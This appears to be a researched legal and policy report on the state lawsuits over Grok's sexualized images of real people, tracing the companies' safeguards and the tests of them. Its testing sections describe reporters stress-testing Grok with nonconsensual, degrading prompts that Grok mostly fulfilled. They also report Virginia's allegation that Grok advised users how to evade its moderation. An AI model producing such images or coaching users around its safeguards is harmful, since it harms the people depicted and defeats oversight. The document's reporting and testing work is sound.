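The estimates are good evidence that Grok made sexualized images on a large scale. Even by the Times's lower figure, at least four in ten of the images Grok was posting were sexualized images of women. A share that large is hard to attribute to a few users who had bypassed the filters.

The estimates are also evidence of notice, meaning that the companies knew or should have known about the problem. Bloomberg published Oh's figures on 7 January, the day before X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The two larger estimates came out on 22 January, the day before the January letter. After that, the companies could not plausibly claim to be unaware of how many images Grok had made. The estimates cannot show what the companies knew in December, when they released the editor to everyone. NCMEC had complained to xAI by then, but about missing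 details in xAI's reports. The estimates therefore help the states most with whatever they can prove Grok did after January.

Nobody has estimated how many of the images were unlawful. That would require knowing whether each image showed a real person, whether that person had consented and how explicit the image was. For images of children, it would also require knowing whether they met the legal definition of CSAM. A court also couldn't work out the number of consumer law violations from the number of images.

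Whether the companies deceived anyone depends on what they told people about Grok and X. In mid-January X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. An image of a woman in an ordinary bikini, made without her consent, might count as unwanted sexual content but not as nudity. To use the images as proof of deception, the states will have to match each kind of image to a specific promise and show that the companies made that promise to consumers in Virginia and Oregon.

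## What safeguards did the companies add in 2026, and did they work?

X's first public response to the flood of images, on 3 January 2026, included no change to Grok. Its Safety account wrote that X removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Ars Technica article *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* points out that X responded after nearly a week of complaints and blamed users. Removal and suspension happen only after Grok has made an image, and they applied only to illegal content, while many of the bikini pictures may have been legal.

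Over the next eleven days the companies changed the tools twice, first with a paywall and then with a block on certain edits.

### The paywall

By Friday 9 January, Grok was telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. X had introduced both features for free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The paywall applied only to X, so non-subscribers could still generate images in the standalone app and, as Holyrood reports, on Grok's website.

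Even on X, the restriction was incomplete. Belanger (2026) reported the same day that users could still edit images for free, in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*. Many outlets had reported a full restriction because Grok's automated reply described one, and Belanger criticized them for treating the chatbot as a company spokesperson. On 14 January, X repeated that only subscribers could use the features, but Molla describes editing an image afterward without a paid account, in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*.

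Jonathan Lewis, X's managing director in the UK, defended the paywall as "an extra layer of protection" because it linked image editing to identifiable subscribers whom X could hold accountable, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. The paywall might deter people who harass strangers anonymously, but they could switch to the free app.

Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, called the paywall "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", Holyrood reports. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). OPB describes the paywall as a response to pressure that included these two bans, but the paywall came first, so the two governments evidently did not think it was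 enough.

Virginia alleges that the paywall let the company profit from the images, according to Claims Journal. Grok's message to users gives the allegation some support, because it advertised an $8 subscription as well as announcing a restriction. Belanger quotes the message, which appeared next to a link, as saying "you can subscribe to unlock these features".

However, the gaps in the paywall also weaken the claim about profit, since people who could edit for free had less reason to pay. On 14 January, X said it had also blocked subscribers from making revealing edits through the @grok account. If that block worked, a subscription openly gave access to such edits for less than a week. Virginia could make the allegation much stronger with records of how many people subscribed after seeing the message and what they then asked Grok to make.

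### What X promised on 14 January

X Safety was much more specific on 14 January, when it said X had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It said this applied to all users, including subscribers. Lewis's explanation makes clear that X meant edits that put people into such clothing, although the wording could be read literally as referring to photographs of people already wearing it.

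X also announced a location-based block on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the editing rule for the Grok account had no such geographical limit.

Gizmodo called the post "pretty confusing" and noted that the rules differed depending on whether users tagged @grok or used the Grok tab on X. The table below combines the statement, as Kapoor quotes it, with Campaign Asia's report that the geoblock on editing would extend to the app.

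| Where a person uses Grok | Editing a photograph to put a real person in revealing clothing | Generating a new image of a real person in revealing clothing |
|---|---|---|
| The @grok account on X | Block in every country | Block where illegal |
| The Grok tab on X | Block where illegal | Block where illegal |
| The standalone app | Block where illegal | No rule mentioned |
| The Grok website | No rule mentioned | No rule mentioned |

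Only the @grok account had a worldwide rule. This was a sensible first step because that account's pictures were the most public, but people in many places could still make the same picture elsewhere and post it on X themselves.

X did not say where it considered such images illegal, so users in Virginia and Oregon could not tell from the statement whether the geoblock applied to them. US laws on intimate deepfakes mostly cover nudity and sexual acts and may not cover bikini pictures, so the geoblock may have done little in either state.

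Some descriptions of the change were broader than the change. Lewis said that "the X platform" no longer allowed these edits, although the worldwide rule covered only one account on it. Bloomberg Law's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), included no such limit. Readers could easily have concluded that Grok had stopped making these images altogether. The companies aren't responsible for the headline, though, and Lewis was explaining how the changes affected Britain.

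Musk's post that evening announced no new safeguard. It described how Grok's adult-content setting was already supposed to work, with nudity limited to imaginary adults. The post dealt only with nudity, and the rules that X and Musk set out that day did not prohibit users from making sexualized pictures of clothed real people in the app where doing so was legal.

### Removing images that already existed

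Blocking new edits does not remove images that were already posted. According to Silverman, X also said in the 14 January statement that it removed high-priority content, including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate found sexualized images of children in public posts the next day. Some of those may not have met the legal definition of CSAM, but they should have been among the first images X checked.

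The attorneys general raised the same problem in the January letter. According to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they welcomed a recent meeting at which xAI described its efforts, but said X had failed to act on users' requests to take down nonconsensual content. They wrote that xAI had to do more than disable the tools, because it had created them and let them "run rampant for a time".

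Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing SpaceXSI over sexualized images of her that users made with Grok. In a defense dated 29 October, SpaceXSI said it had removed the images that broke its terms and left up others that a reasonable viewer would recognize as AI-generated and implausible, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Judging images by whether they would fool a viewer doesn't help a person who objects to being sexualized at all.

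Asato also wants a court order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" that would prevent Grok from making manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to such an order.

### The Reuters tests

Reuters published the most detailed test of the January changes in early February. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how they asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The reporters made up scenarios in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. In some, they said the person was shy or had survived abuse.

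Reporters tested Grok from 14 to 16 January, and it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%.

The first round began on the day of X's announcement, so an unfinished rollout might explain some of those results. That explanation is much weaker for the second round, two weeks later. The lower rate in the second round could reflect an improvement, but with so few prompts it could also be chance. Reuters asked whether the companies had changed anything between the rounds and got no answer. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

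Even the failed requests are weak evidence that a safeguard was working. Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In other cases it gave no response, a generic error or a picture of a different, apparently invented person. Some of these may have been ordinary malfunctions rather than deliberate blocks.

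The reporters also tried identical or near-identical prompts on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is close to the comparison Virginia needs for its claim about industry standards, because the requests were plain and involved photographs of real people. But the tests date from January, and the states would still need to show how rivals behaved in December.

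The test also undercuts part of the companies' explanation. In November they said that abusers had worked "aggressively" to get around the safeguards, but the Reuters reporters stated in their prompts that the person did not consent, which should have made the requests easy for a filter to catch.

But the results do not show that X broke its most specific promise. Reuters found that the public @grok account was no longer producing sexualized images in the same volume, and that the failures came from the privately used Grok chatbot, which the worldwide rule of 14 January did not cover. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce either. The failures therefore mostly involved uses that X's announcement had not covered.

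Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that MediaNama, an Indian publication on technology policy, observed the @grok account still undressing women in photographs that users submitted, with restrictions that varied between paid accounts. If MediaNama made those observations after 14 January, they more directly contradict what X had said about all users. Particle.news is an aggregator and gives no number of attempts, so its report is a useful lead for the states but much weaker evidence than the Reuters count.

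The Washington Times (2026) also noted on 15 January that multiple reports suggested the new block was not yet working. Some early examples are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. Molla saw Grok answer a subscriber with a picture of a woman in a bikini, but the woman did not appear to be a real person, so the picture was consistent with X's rule.

### Later changes and the November statement

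The companies have given few dates for changes after mid-January. On 27 January, X revised its published explanation of how it automatically enforces its child-protection rules. Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, found the revision only in the British version. It added a mention of "artificial intelligence models", which Duong judged to be mainly updated wording. The revision is not evidence that X improved the system itself.

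xAI's improved reports to NCMEC help investigators find offenders, but they don't prevent Grok from making explicit images. Mindgard's July test showed that a skilled tester could still get them.

The companies described their protections more fully on 23 November, the day the states sued. They said the protections are "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people", and that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterward. According to Silverman, they also said they take action against accounts, notify law enforcement, and keep testing and adjusting the protections as abusers change tactics.

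The statement does not say how often the classifiers make mistakes or how many accounts the companies have acted against. It also does not mention a separate check on photos that users upload.

### The Virginia investigators' tests

Investigators from the Virginia attorney general's office tested Grok shortly before the state sued and got inconsistent results, according to Popular AI. Virginia also says that Grok advised users on how to avoid its moderation.

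These tests matter because they are the closest in time to the November statement. The Reuters tests are ten months older, so the companies can reasonably reply that they have changed the system since. If Virginia is right about the advice, it is also harder to blame only users for getting around the safeguards, since the companies' own product was helping them.

But "inconsistent" could describe a filter that misses one request in fifty or one that misses every other request. News reports of the complaint don't say how many prompts the investigators used, whether they tested the @grok account, the app or the website, or whether the images they obtained were explicit or merely sexualized. The word also implies that Grok refused some requests, which supports the companies' claim that their filters work. The investigators work for the plaintiff, so the companies will probably ask for their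 complete records, including the prompts that Grok refused.

### Weighing the two accounts

The number of sexualized images could have fallen sharply while Grok continued to make some. If the January changes had been in force from 29 December and had stopped 99% of the roughly three million images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, about 30,000 would still have appeared in eleven days. That would have been a huge improvement, but the safeguards would still have failed the people in the remaining images.

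Reuters' observation about the @grok account is good evidence that public output fell, but it is harder to tell why. The paywall alone would have excluded most users from the easiest route, the block should have stopped many of the rest, and some people may have lost interest in the trend. The fall on X also doesn't show how many deepfakes people were making in the app.

The companies' claim that they "acted promptly" is less convincing. The surge began between 29 and 31 December, and X announced the block on @grok edits about two weeks later. X's first response added no technical safeguard, and its second, a paywall, left free routes open. By the time the paywall appeared, Grok had posted nearly all of the images behind the three-million estimate. A reliable filter may take two weeks to build, but the paywall showed that the companies could withdraw the feature from most users much faster.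 They could presumably have suspended image editing for everyone while they built the filter.

Oregon alleges that the 14 January measures did not fully solve the problem, citing later tests and investigations, and the tests support that. But the two states are suing over what consumers were told, so each failure has to contradict something the companies had already said. On 3 January X mainly promised to punish users and remove illegal material. Evidence that X ignored such material would contradict that promise better than evidence that Grok kept making bikini pictures. The paywall message included no promise about content.

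The statement of 14 January is easier for the states to challenge, but mainly over failures on the @grok account. A sexualized edit made in the app in Virginia, where the geoblock may not have applied, does not clearly contradict it. To use such an edit as evidence, the states would have to rely on broader assurances, such as X's "zero tolerance" policy, or argue that X misled people by announcing a partial block without making its limits clear. The second argument seems fairly strong because many people misunderstood the announcement.

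The November statement has fewer gaps, because it covers "any request" for explicit images of real people and does not limit the promise to one account or region. Virginia's investigators finished their tests before the companies issued it, so to challenge it the state would need either newer results or evidence that the system had not changed since those tests. The statement also says only that the protections are "designed to" refuse, so an explicit image of a real person would show that they had failed on that occasion. To prove the statement false, the states would probably need internal records showing that the companies knew the protections regularly let such requests through.

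## How did the states get from a letter in January to lawsuits in November?

On 14 January 2026, California became the first US state to announce an investigation of Grok's sexual images, according to *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot* (Miller, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom called for an investigation the same day and accused xAI of hosting "a breeding ground for predators" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called Grok's role "shocking" and urged xAI to act immediately.

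Five months earlier, consumer groups had asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), dated 14 August. The groups suggested that spicy mode might break laws on nonconsensual intimate images, children's online privacy, or unfair and deceptive trade practices. Virginia and Oregon eventually sued under their own deceptive trade practices laws, so officials had the outline of that legal theory well before the images spread widely on X.

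Bonta sent his cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, two days after X announced its new limits on Grok, so he evidently did not think they were enough. According to the California Attorney General's Office, he told xAI to stop making or publishing sexually explicit fakes of minors or people who had not consented, and to stop helping anyone else do so. He also told it to stop creating, or helping to spread, images of sexual conduct involving anyone who was or appeared to be under 18.

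The ban on helping others matters because xAI blamed its users for the images, and under Bonta's theory, a company that supplies the tool can be responsible too. But much of his letter was narrower than the public complaints about Grok. It covered "sexually explicit" fakes of adults, which probably leaves out most of the bikini pictures. He relied on California's civil and criminal laws against explicit fakes and its law against unfair business practices.

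Bonta gave xAI five days to explain its plans, and that deadline passed on 21 January. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI*, an entry in an online tracker of technology regulation, lists the case as under investigation, with the cease-and-desist letter as the latest step. California had not sued by the time Virginia and Oregon did.

### The January letter

Four attorneys general led the joint letter of 23 January: William Tong of Connecticut, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and Derek Brown of Utah, according to Cozen O'Connor's *AGs Demand XAI Do More To Stop Grok Deepfakes* (2026). Tong and Jackson are Democrats, and Sunday and Brown are Republicans. Jackson and Brown had formed a bipartisan task force on AI the year before, and it first met a week before the letter, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's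 *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). That partnership may help explain how the four gathered 35 signatures within four weeks of the start of the surge.

The signatories represented 31 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. The states included Democratic ones such as New York and Illinois and Republican ones such as Idaho, Oklahoma and Wyoming. The attorneys general of California, Texas and Florida, the three most populous states, did not sign. California's attorney general, Bonta, already had his own investigation, which may be why he didn't sign.

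The attorneys general sent the letter to xAI rather than filing it in a court, and the company had no legal duty to answer. At least one report, in LegalReader, mistakenly called the letter a "lawsuit".

The attorneys general acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems and that "bad actors" among users were involved. But according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, they wrote that Grok "merits special attention" because it made abusive images easy to produce and was part of a social network with a huge audience. They also cited reports that Grok had made thousands of images of children in minimal clothing.

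The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* quotes the January letter's sharpest accusation, that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". Jones and Rayfield both used versions of that phrase when they sued. The signatories had written only that this "appears" to be so, and Kelley Drye did not read them as accusing xAI of designing Grok for malicious purposes. The two states now allege outright that the companies deliberately left the safeguards weak.

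The attorneys general credited xAI with meeting a group of them to discuss how it was preventing and removing the images and reporting users to the police, and with recent measures that appeared to have reduced the number of images. Sunday said he was "encouraged" by the company's willingness to meet. Brian Schwalb of the District of Columbia, who also signed the letter, was much harsher. In his office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, he accused X of having encouraged "nonconsensual deepfake pornography" and profited from it.

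They asked xAI to explain how it would do four things:

1. Make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* adds that they wanted the new safeguards to reduce the images throughout X and Grok, not just put them behind a paywall.
2. Eliminate the images that Grok had already produced.
3. Act against the users who had made them, by suspending accounts and reporting people to the authorities.
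4. Let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. At a minimum, users should be able to stop the @grok account from replying to their posts or editing their pictures at someone else's request.

The last demand would let users switch off all Grok edits of their photographs. Unlike the other demands, it does not depend on identifying abusive requests or images, and filters will sometimes get that wrong. The control would not protect people who have no X account, though, or stop someone from saving a picture and uploading it to the standalone app.

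### What xAI answered and what the states say is still undone

The meeting that the attorneys general praised took place before they sent the letter. Their announcements and the coverage of the November lawsuits do not mention a written reply from xAI. The companies' statement of 23 November is relevant to several of the demands, but it came ten months later and in response to different accusations.

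The letter demanded an end to Grok's ability to make nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM. According to The Record, both states allege that Grok can still make such intimate images, as well as other sexualized images of people without their consent. The states' evidence from after the letter is strongest on this demand. It comes from the second round of Reuters tests, which began four days after the letter, and from the Virginia investigators' own tests. But the Reuters reporters did not ask for explicit images, so their results show less about intimate images and CSAM. In their November statement, the companies addressed this demand only for explicit images.

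**Removing existing images.** The states' most striking evidence is that sexualized images of children were still public on 15 January, but that was eight days before the letter, so it can't show that xAI ignored the attorneys general. The Asato case provides more useful evidence of what happened afterward. SpaceXSI said in its defense that it had left up some images of Asato that it considered implausible. The demand covers those images if they count as intimate, because the attorneys general made no exception for implausible ones.

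The companies have their best answer to the demand that they act against users: they say they take action against accounts, and SpaceX has itself sued users. Virginia alleges that they were slow to respond when users traded ways around Grok's limits, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). That is mainly a complaint about unfixed gaps in the product, which a company could leave open even while suspending everyone it caught.

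**Letting users block edits.** News reports of the two complaints do not mention this demand, and they do not say whether X has since given users such a control. It would be strange for the states to drop it, because the control would have protected the people Jones says he is suing for, Virginians with X accounts. But failing to offer a setting is not in itself a deceptive statement, so the states would have to connect the omission to something the companies promised or should have disclosed.

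The other demands have the same problem, because the two suits are largely about what the companies told consumers. Even if xAI had met all four demands in February, it could still be liable for false assurances it gave in December or January.

### The ten months between

Kelley Drye noted at the time that most of the signatories had not announced a formal investigation when they wrote to xAI, and described them as using "the power of the pen and press". The firm expected attorneys general to keep testing how far the Constitution let them regulate AI while federal guidance remained unclear. In early February, Miller (2026) wrote in *US state enforcement actions over Grok sexual deepfakes a warning* that the states were also targeting other generative AI companies.

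Claims Journal reports that several states announced investigations of Grok over the following months, but does not name them. Little about these investigations is public. Virginia's is the easiest to follow because its staff tested Grok and SpaceX had told investors by October that the state might sue. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Baltimore sued in March under its own consumer-protection law, arguing that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people. Virginia and Oregon therefore had a model for a complaint based on broken promises of safety, though no court has ruled on Baltimore's argument.

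Neither Jones nor Rayfield said in the announcements why his state sued before the other 33 signatories. Some likely reasons apply to nearly all the signatories. Much of the evidence in the two complaints comes from news reports, which any state could have used, and every state has some law against deceiving consumers. Party doesn't explain much either, since both men are Democrats but so are many of the signatories who haven't sued.

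The clearest difference is that both states hired Matthew Platkin's law firm, which Stanciuc called "outside firepower". A shared firm can do much of the research once and use it in both cases, which fits with both offices calling the complaints "separate but similar". It also gives each state more lawyers for a long case against a very large company. Hiring the firm may have enabled the two states to sue first, or they may have hired it only after deciding to sue. The coverage does not say when they hired it.

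Other states may be taking the slower route of investigating before they sue. During an investigation, an attorney general can often demand documents from the company, including the kind of internal messages that Virginia and Oregon will now have to seek through discovery.

Jones's remark that attorneys general had "stepped into the breach" left by federal inaction explains why states are involved, but not why these two led, and it slightly overstates the inaction. In their January letter, the attorneys general themselves reminded xAI that a federal law, the Take It Down Act, would soon require it to honor removal requests. The Senate also unanimously passed the Defiance Act that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. The remark better describes AI regulation in general, much of which Congress has left to the states.

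### The two offices' other technology cases

Both offices had other technology cases. Rayfield's office presents the Grok suit as part of his Keeping Kids Safe Initiative, according to Duncan. A week earlier, Oregon had sued OpenAI for $2 billion over allegations that ChatGPT endangered children, as reported in Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), a blog post summarizing a CBS News interview with both attorneys general. Oregon had also settled with Meta earlier in the year.

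Virginia appears to have taken part in the Meta settlement too, since its Attorney General's Office has a web page that answers residents' questions about it. In the CBS interview, Jones pointed to the changes that followed the settlement and said he hoped the new suits would push big technology companies toward stronger standards.

This suggests that Jones might accept a negotiated agreement. In a settlement, a company can promise to change its product without a court deciding whether it broke the law. Rayfield focused more on money in the interview. He argued that companies that fall behind in AI make calculated decisions about safety, and that some treat legal risk as a cost of doing business. If he is right, an agreement that left SpaceX better off than if it had built the safeguards on time would do little to change those decisions.

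The OpenAI suit also makes it harder to argue that Oregon is singling out Musk. Rayfield sued one of Musk's main competitors only days before he sued SpaceX, over a related concern about children. The allegations differ, though, and one other case does not prove that Oregon treats all AI companies alike.

### Investigations abroad

Governments outside the United States reacted at about the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok before California announced its investigation. Japan opened an investigation in January into Grok's role in spreading sexualized images of people without their consent, and Canada widened one it had begun in February 2025, Bloomberg Government reported. The European Union opened its own investigation into the use of Grok to create and distribute CSAM on 26 January, three days after the attorneys general wrote to xAI. The reports of the November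 lawsuits do not include the results of any of these investigations.

### What a letter can do that a lawsuit cannot

The attorneys general sent their letter 25 days after the surge of images began, and Virginia and Oregon sued ten months later. The attorneys general could send the letter quickly because they didn't have to prove anything first. The images were still spreading in January, and even a successful lawsuit would have come too late to help most of the people whose pictures users were altering that month.

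Signing a letter is also much less risky for a state than suing, since a state that sues must pay for the case and might lose. This probably helps explain why the letter had 35 signatories from both parties, while the lawsuits have two Democratic plaintiffs. The companies can dismiss the suits as partisan much more easily than they could a demand from Utah and Oklahoma. The Republican signatories do not necessarily disagree with the suits, however.

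Attorneys general can also ask in a letter for things the law may not require. The control over edits is the best example. Kelley Drye noted that attorneys general use letters to raise awareness and bring about change even without a clear path to an enforcement action. A judge can order a company to offer that control only if the order is a proper remedy for a violation the state has proved.

The letter did not require xAI to change anything, hand over documents, admit fault or pay anyone. In a lawsuit, the companies have to respond or risk losing by default. If the cases survive the early motions, the states can demand internal records and question employees under oath, and a judge can eventually order changes and penalties. Many such cases settle, so the companies may still admit nothing.

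The letter may also help the states in court. From 23 January the companies had written notice from 35 attorneys general that Grok was producing these images and that a paywall was not enough. If Virginia and Oregon can show that the companies made false reassurances to consumers later in 2026, the letter will make it much harder for the companies to call those statements honest mistakes.

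## Why are SpaceX, SpaceX Super Intelligence and X Corp. the defendants?

The states sued four companies because no single company did everything they allege. Space Exploration Technologies Corp., the rocket and satellite-internet company usually called SpaceX, is the parent of the other three. It is a Texas corporation listed on the Nasdaq.

| Defendant | What it owns or runs | Probable name in early 2026 |
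|---|---|---|
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. | Parent company of the whole group | Same |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | AI business that developed Grok | X.AI Corp. |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | AI business that developed Grok | X.AI LLC |
| X Corp. | The social network X | Same |

The earlier names of the two AI companies are inferred from the Baltimore case. In March, City of Baltimore named X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC alongside SpaceX and X Corp., and treated the first two together as Grok's developer. It is unclear how they divide the work, though PPC Land (2026) describes X.AI LLC as the Nevada company behind Grok's language model.

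Some reports of the lawsuits confuse the parent company with its AI subsidiary. Stanciuc calls SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. "the company on the receiving end" and says it issued an October notice to investors. But the parent, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., is the listed company and makes the group's reports to investors. Claims Journal also opens its article by naming only SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. as the defendant. In Oregon's announcement, Duncan uses "xAI" for the AI and social media subsidiaries together, so an accusation against "xAI" there may include X Corp.

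### How SpaceX came to own Grok and X

xAI acquired X's holding company on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document it filed before selling shares to the public. Grok Imagine was available by August of that year. Grok's developer and X therefore already belonged to the same group when the image tools came out.

SpaceX acquired xAI's holding company, and X with it, on 2 February 2026. It went public on 12 June. In October it renamed the AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence. The business had also been called SpaceXAI for a time.

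A corporation keeps its legal liabilities when its owner or name changes, so these changes do not protect Grok's developers or X Corp. from claims about 2025. The AI companies built the tool and wrote its instructions, while X Corp. runs the network where the @grok account posted the pictures. X's Safety account posted the January promises about edits on X. If a judge looks at each defendant separately, the states' evidence of missing safeguards may be strongest against the AI companies, and their evidence of false promises may be strongest against X Corp.

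### The purchase came after most of the images

The case against SpaceX itself is harder to make. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualized images covers a period that ended on 8 January, 25 days before SpaceX bought xAI. By the time of the purchase, X had announced its block on @grok edits, and the 35 attorneys general had sent the January letter.

The Virginia Attorney General's Office describes SpaceX as the conglomerate that "developed the Grok family of large language models". That may be acceptable shorthand for the whole group today, but xAI launched Grok in 2023, more than two years before SpaceX owned xAI. Nanguneri (2026) reports in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* that Oregon's suit "traces back to the creation of Grok AI" and asks the company to give up its profits from the tool. SpaceX can argue that any profit from before February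 2026 went to a company it did not yet own.

In the registration statement, SpaceX recast its past results to include xAI and X for all the periods it presented, because the sales were "between entities under common control". This is an accounting presentation. It does not show that SpaceX was running Grok in 2025, or make SpaceX responsible for what xAI did before the purchase.

SpaceX and xAI were under common control, with Musk leading both, which makes it difficult for SpaceX to claim that xAI's problems caught it by surprise. On the day of the purchase, Law360 (2026) reported criticism of xAI over an "avalanche" of nonconsensual, sexually explicit material that Grok was said to be producing. It also reported California's demand that xAI stop, and a lawsuit by the influencer Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. SpaceX knew, or easily could have known, that it was buying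 a company in legal trouble, but buying xAI with that knowledge does not mean SpaceX caused the problem.

Plaintiffs have differed on whether to sue the parent company, SpaceX. Three plaintiffs, two of them minors, sued only X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC in a *Class Action Complaint* filed on 16 March, six weeks after the purchase. Baltimore sued eight days later and named SpaceX as a defendant too.

### When a parent company is liable

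American law normally treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate, even if the parent owns every share. The US Supreme Court applied that principle in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over who had to pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant. The Court held that owning a subsidiary did not make the parent liable, but that a parent could be liable for its own part in running the plant. State courts start from the same principle, although *Bestfoods* concerned a federal pollution law and does not decide what Virginia's and Oregon's consumer laws mean.

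The states face two obstacles to holding SpaceX liable. SpaceX did not own xAI when most of the images appeared, and even now its subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies, run Grok and X. The states have four main ways to hold the parent company liable, but most overcome only one of these obstacles.

The states could try to hold SpaceX liable for its own conduct by showing that people acting for it designed Grok's features, approved its safeguards or made promises to consumers. This would avoid the problem that the companies are legally separate, but probably only for events after 2 February. For earlier events, the states would need evidence that SpaceX was taking part in another company's business. Evidence that SpaceX decided to keep spicy mode after the purchase would help them much more than evidence of what it knew beforehand.

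A court can sometimes ignore the legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiary, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Ordinary control is not enough, because every parent can choose its subsidiary's directors. Under *Amfac Foods v. International Systems*, a 1982 Oregon Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff must show that the owner controlled the company, misused that control, and so left the plaintiff unable to get an adequate remedy from the company. The last requirement would be hard to meet if the AI companies and X Corp. can pay what they owe. A court might instead apply the law of the state where the subsidiary was formed, which for the LLC appears to be Nevada.

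A buyer can agree to take on a company's liabilities, and a company that absorbs another in a merger normally inherits them. Either could make SpaceX liable for conduct before the deal, depending on the deal's terms. SpaceX calls the deal a merger, but it also describes xAI's holding company as an acquisition, and the companies that ran Grok and X still exist. This suggests that those companies kept their liabilities. The states would need the merger agreement to prove otherwise.

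The states could rely on conduct since SpaceX's purchase in February. Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued, and the company's latest description of its safeguards dates from 23 November. This evidence supports a case against SpaceX much better than the January images, which predate the purchase. But the November statement came from a SpaceX Super Intelligence spokesperson, so the states would still have to connect it to the parent company.

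In their public statements, the states rely mostly on SpaceX's own conduct. Rayfield says that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards", and Virginia's office says that SpaceX operates X and developed Grok. But according to The Record, the states allege that executives "at a subsidiary" decided to allow the images. If executives at xAI made that decision before SpaceX bought the company, it is evidence against xAI and not directly against SpaceX. Neither state's announcement mentions piercing the corporate veil or an agreement by SpaceX to take over xAI's liabilities.

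Virginia also accuses the companies as a group in the passage The Record quotes, writing that the weak safeguards were a feature "for these defendants". Parent companies commonly object to such group accusations and ask the judge to make the plaintiff state what each company did. Judges often let the plaintiff file a more detailed complaint, so the objection may only delay the case.

SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Starbase, Texas, could also argue that the Virginia and Oregon courts have no power over it in these cases. Selling satellite internet to people in Oregon would give the state's courts authority over disputes about that service, but not automatically over a dispute about a subsidiary's chatbot. This argument would be much weaker for the companies that offered Grok and X to people in the two states.

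The group has presented the LLC as a separate company in court. In April 2026, two months after the purchase, xAI LLC sued in its own name to block Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems. SpaceX can cite that case to argue that its subsidiary was still running its own business, though the case is weak evidence of who made the decisions on image safeguards.

If a judge dismissed SpaceX, the states could continue against the other three defendants and still seek penalties for the December images and an order to change Grok. They would lose a direct claim on the parent company's money, which would matter most if a penalty exceeded what the subsidiaries could pay. They would also find it harder to get records from SpaceX, although courts can require documents from companies that are not defendants.

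### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX filed the first version of its share prospectus on 20 May 2026. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that the company warned there that modes with fewer safety filters could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. SpaceX named two such modes, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company as telling investors that these modes may be "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings".

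Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX wrote more specifically that Spicy mode presented "heightened risks", including "the generation of potentially explicit content", and raised the issue of consent, as MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports. SpaceX also named the European Union's AI Act and AI laws in California and New York as particular regulatory risks for xAI.

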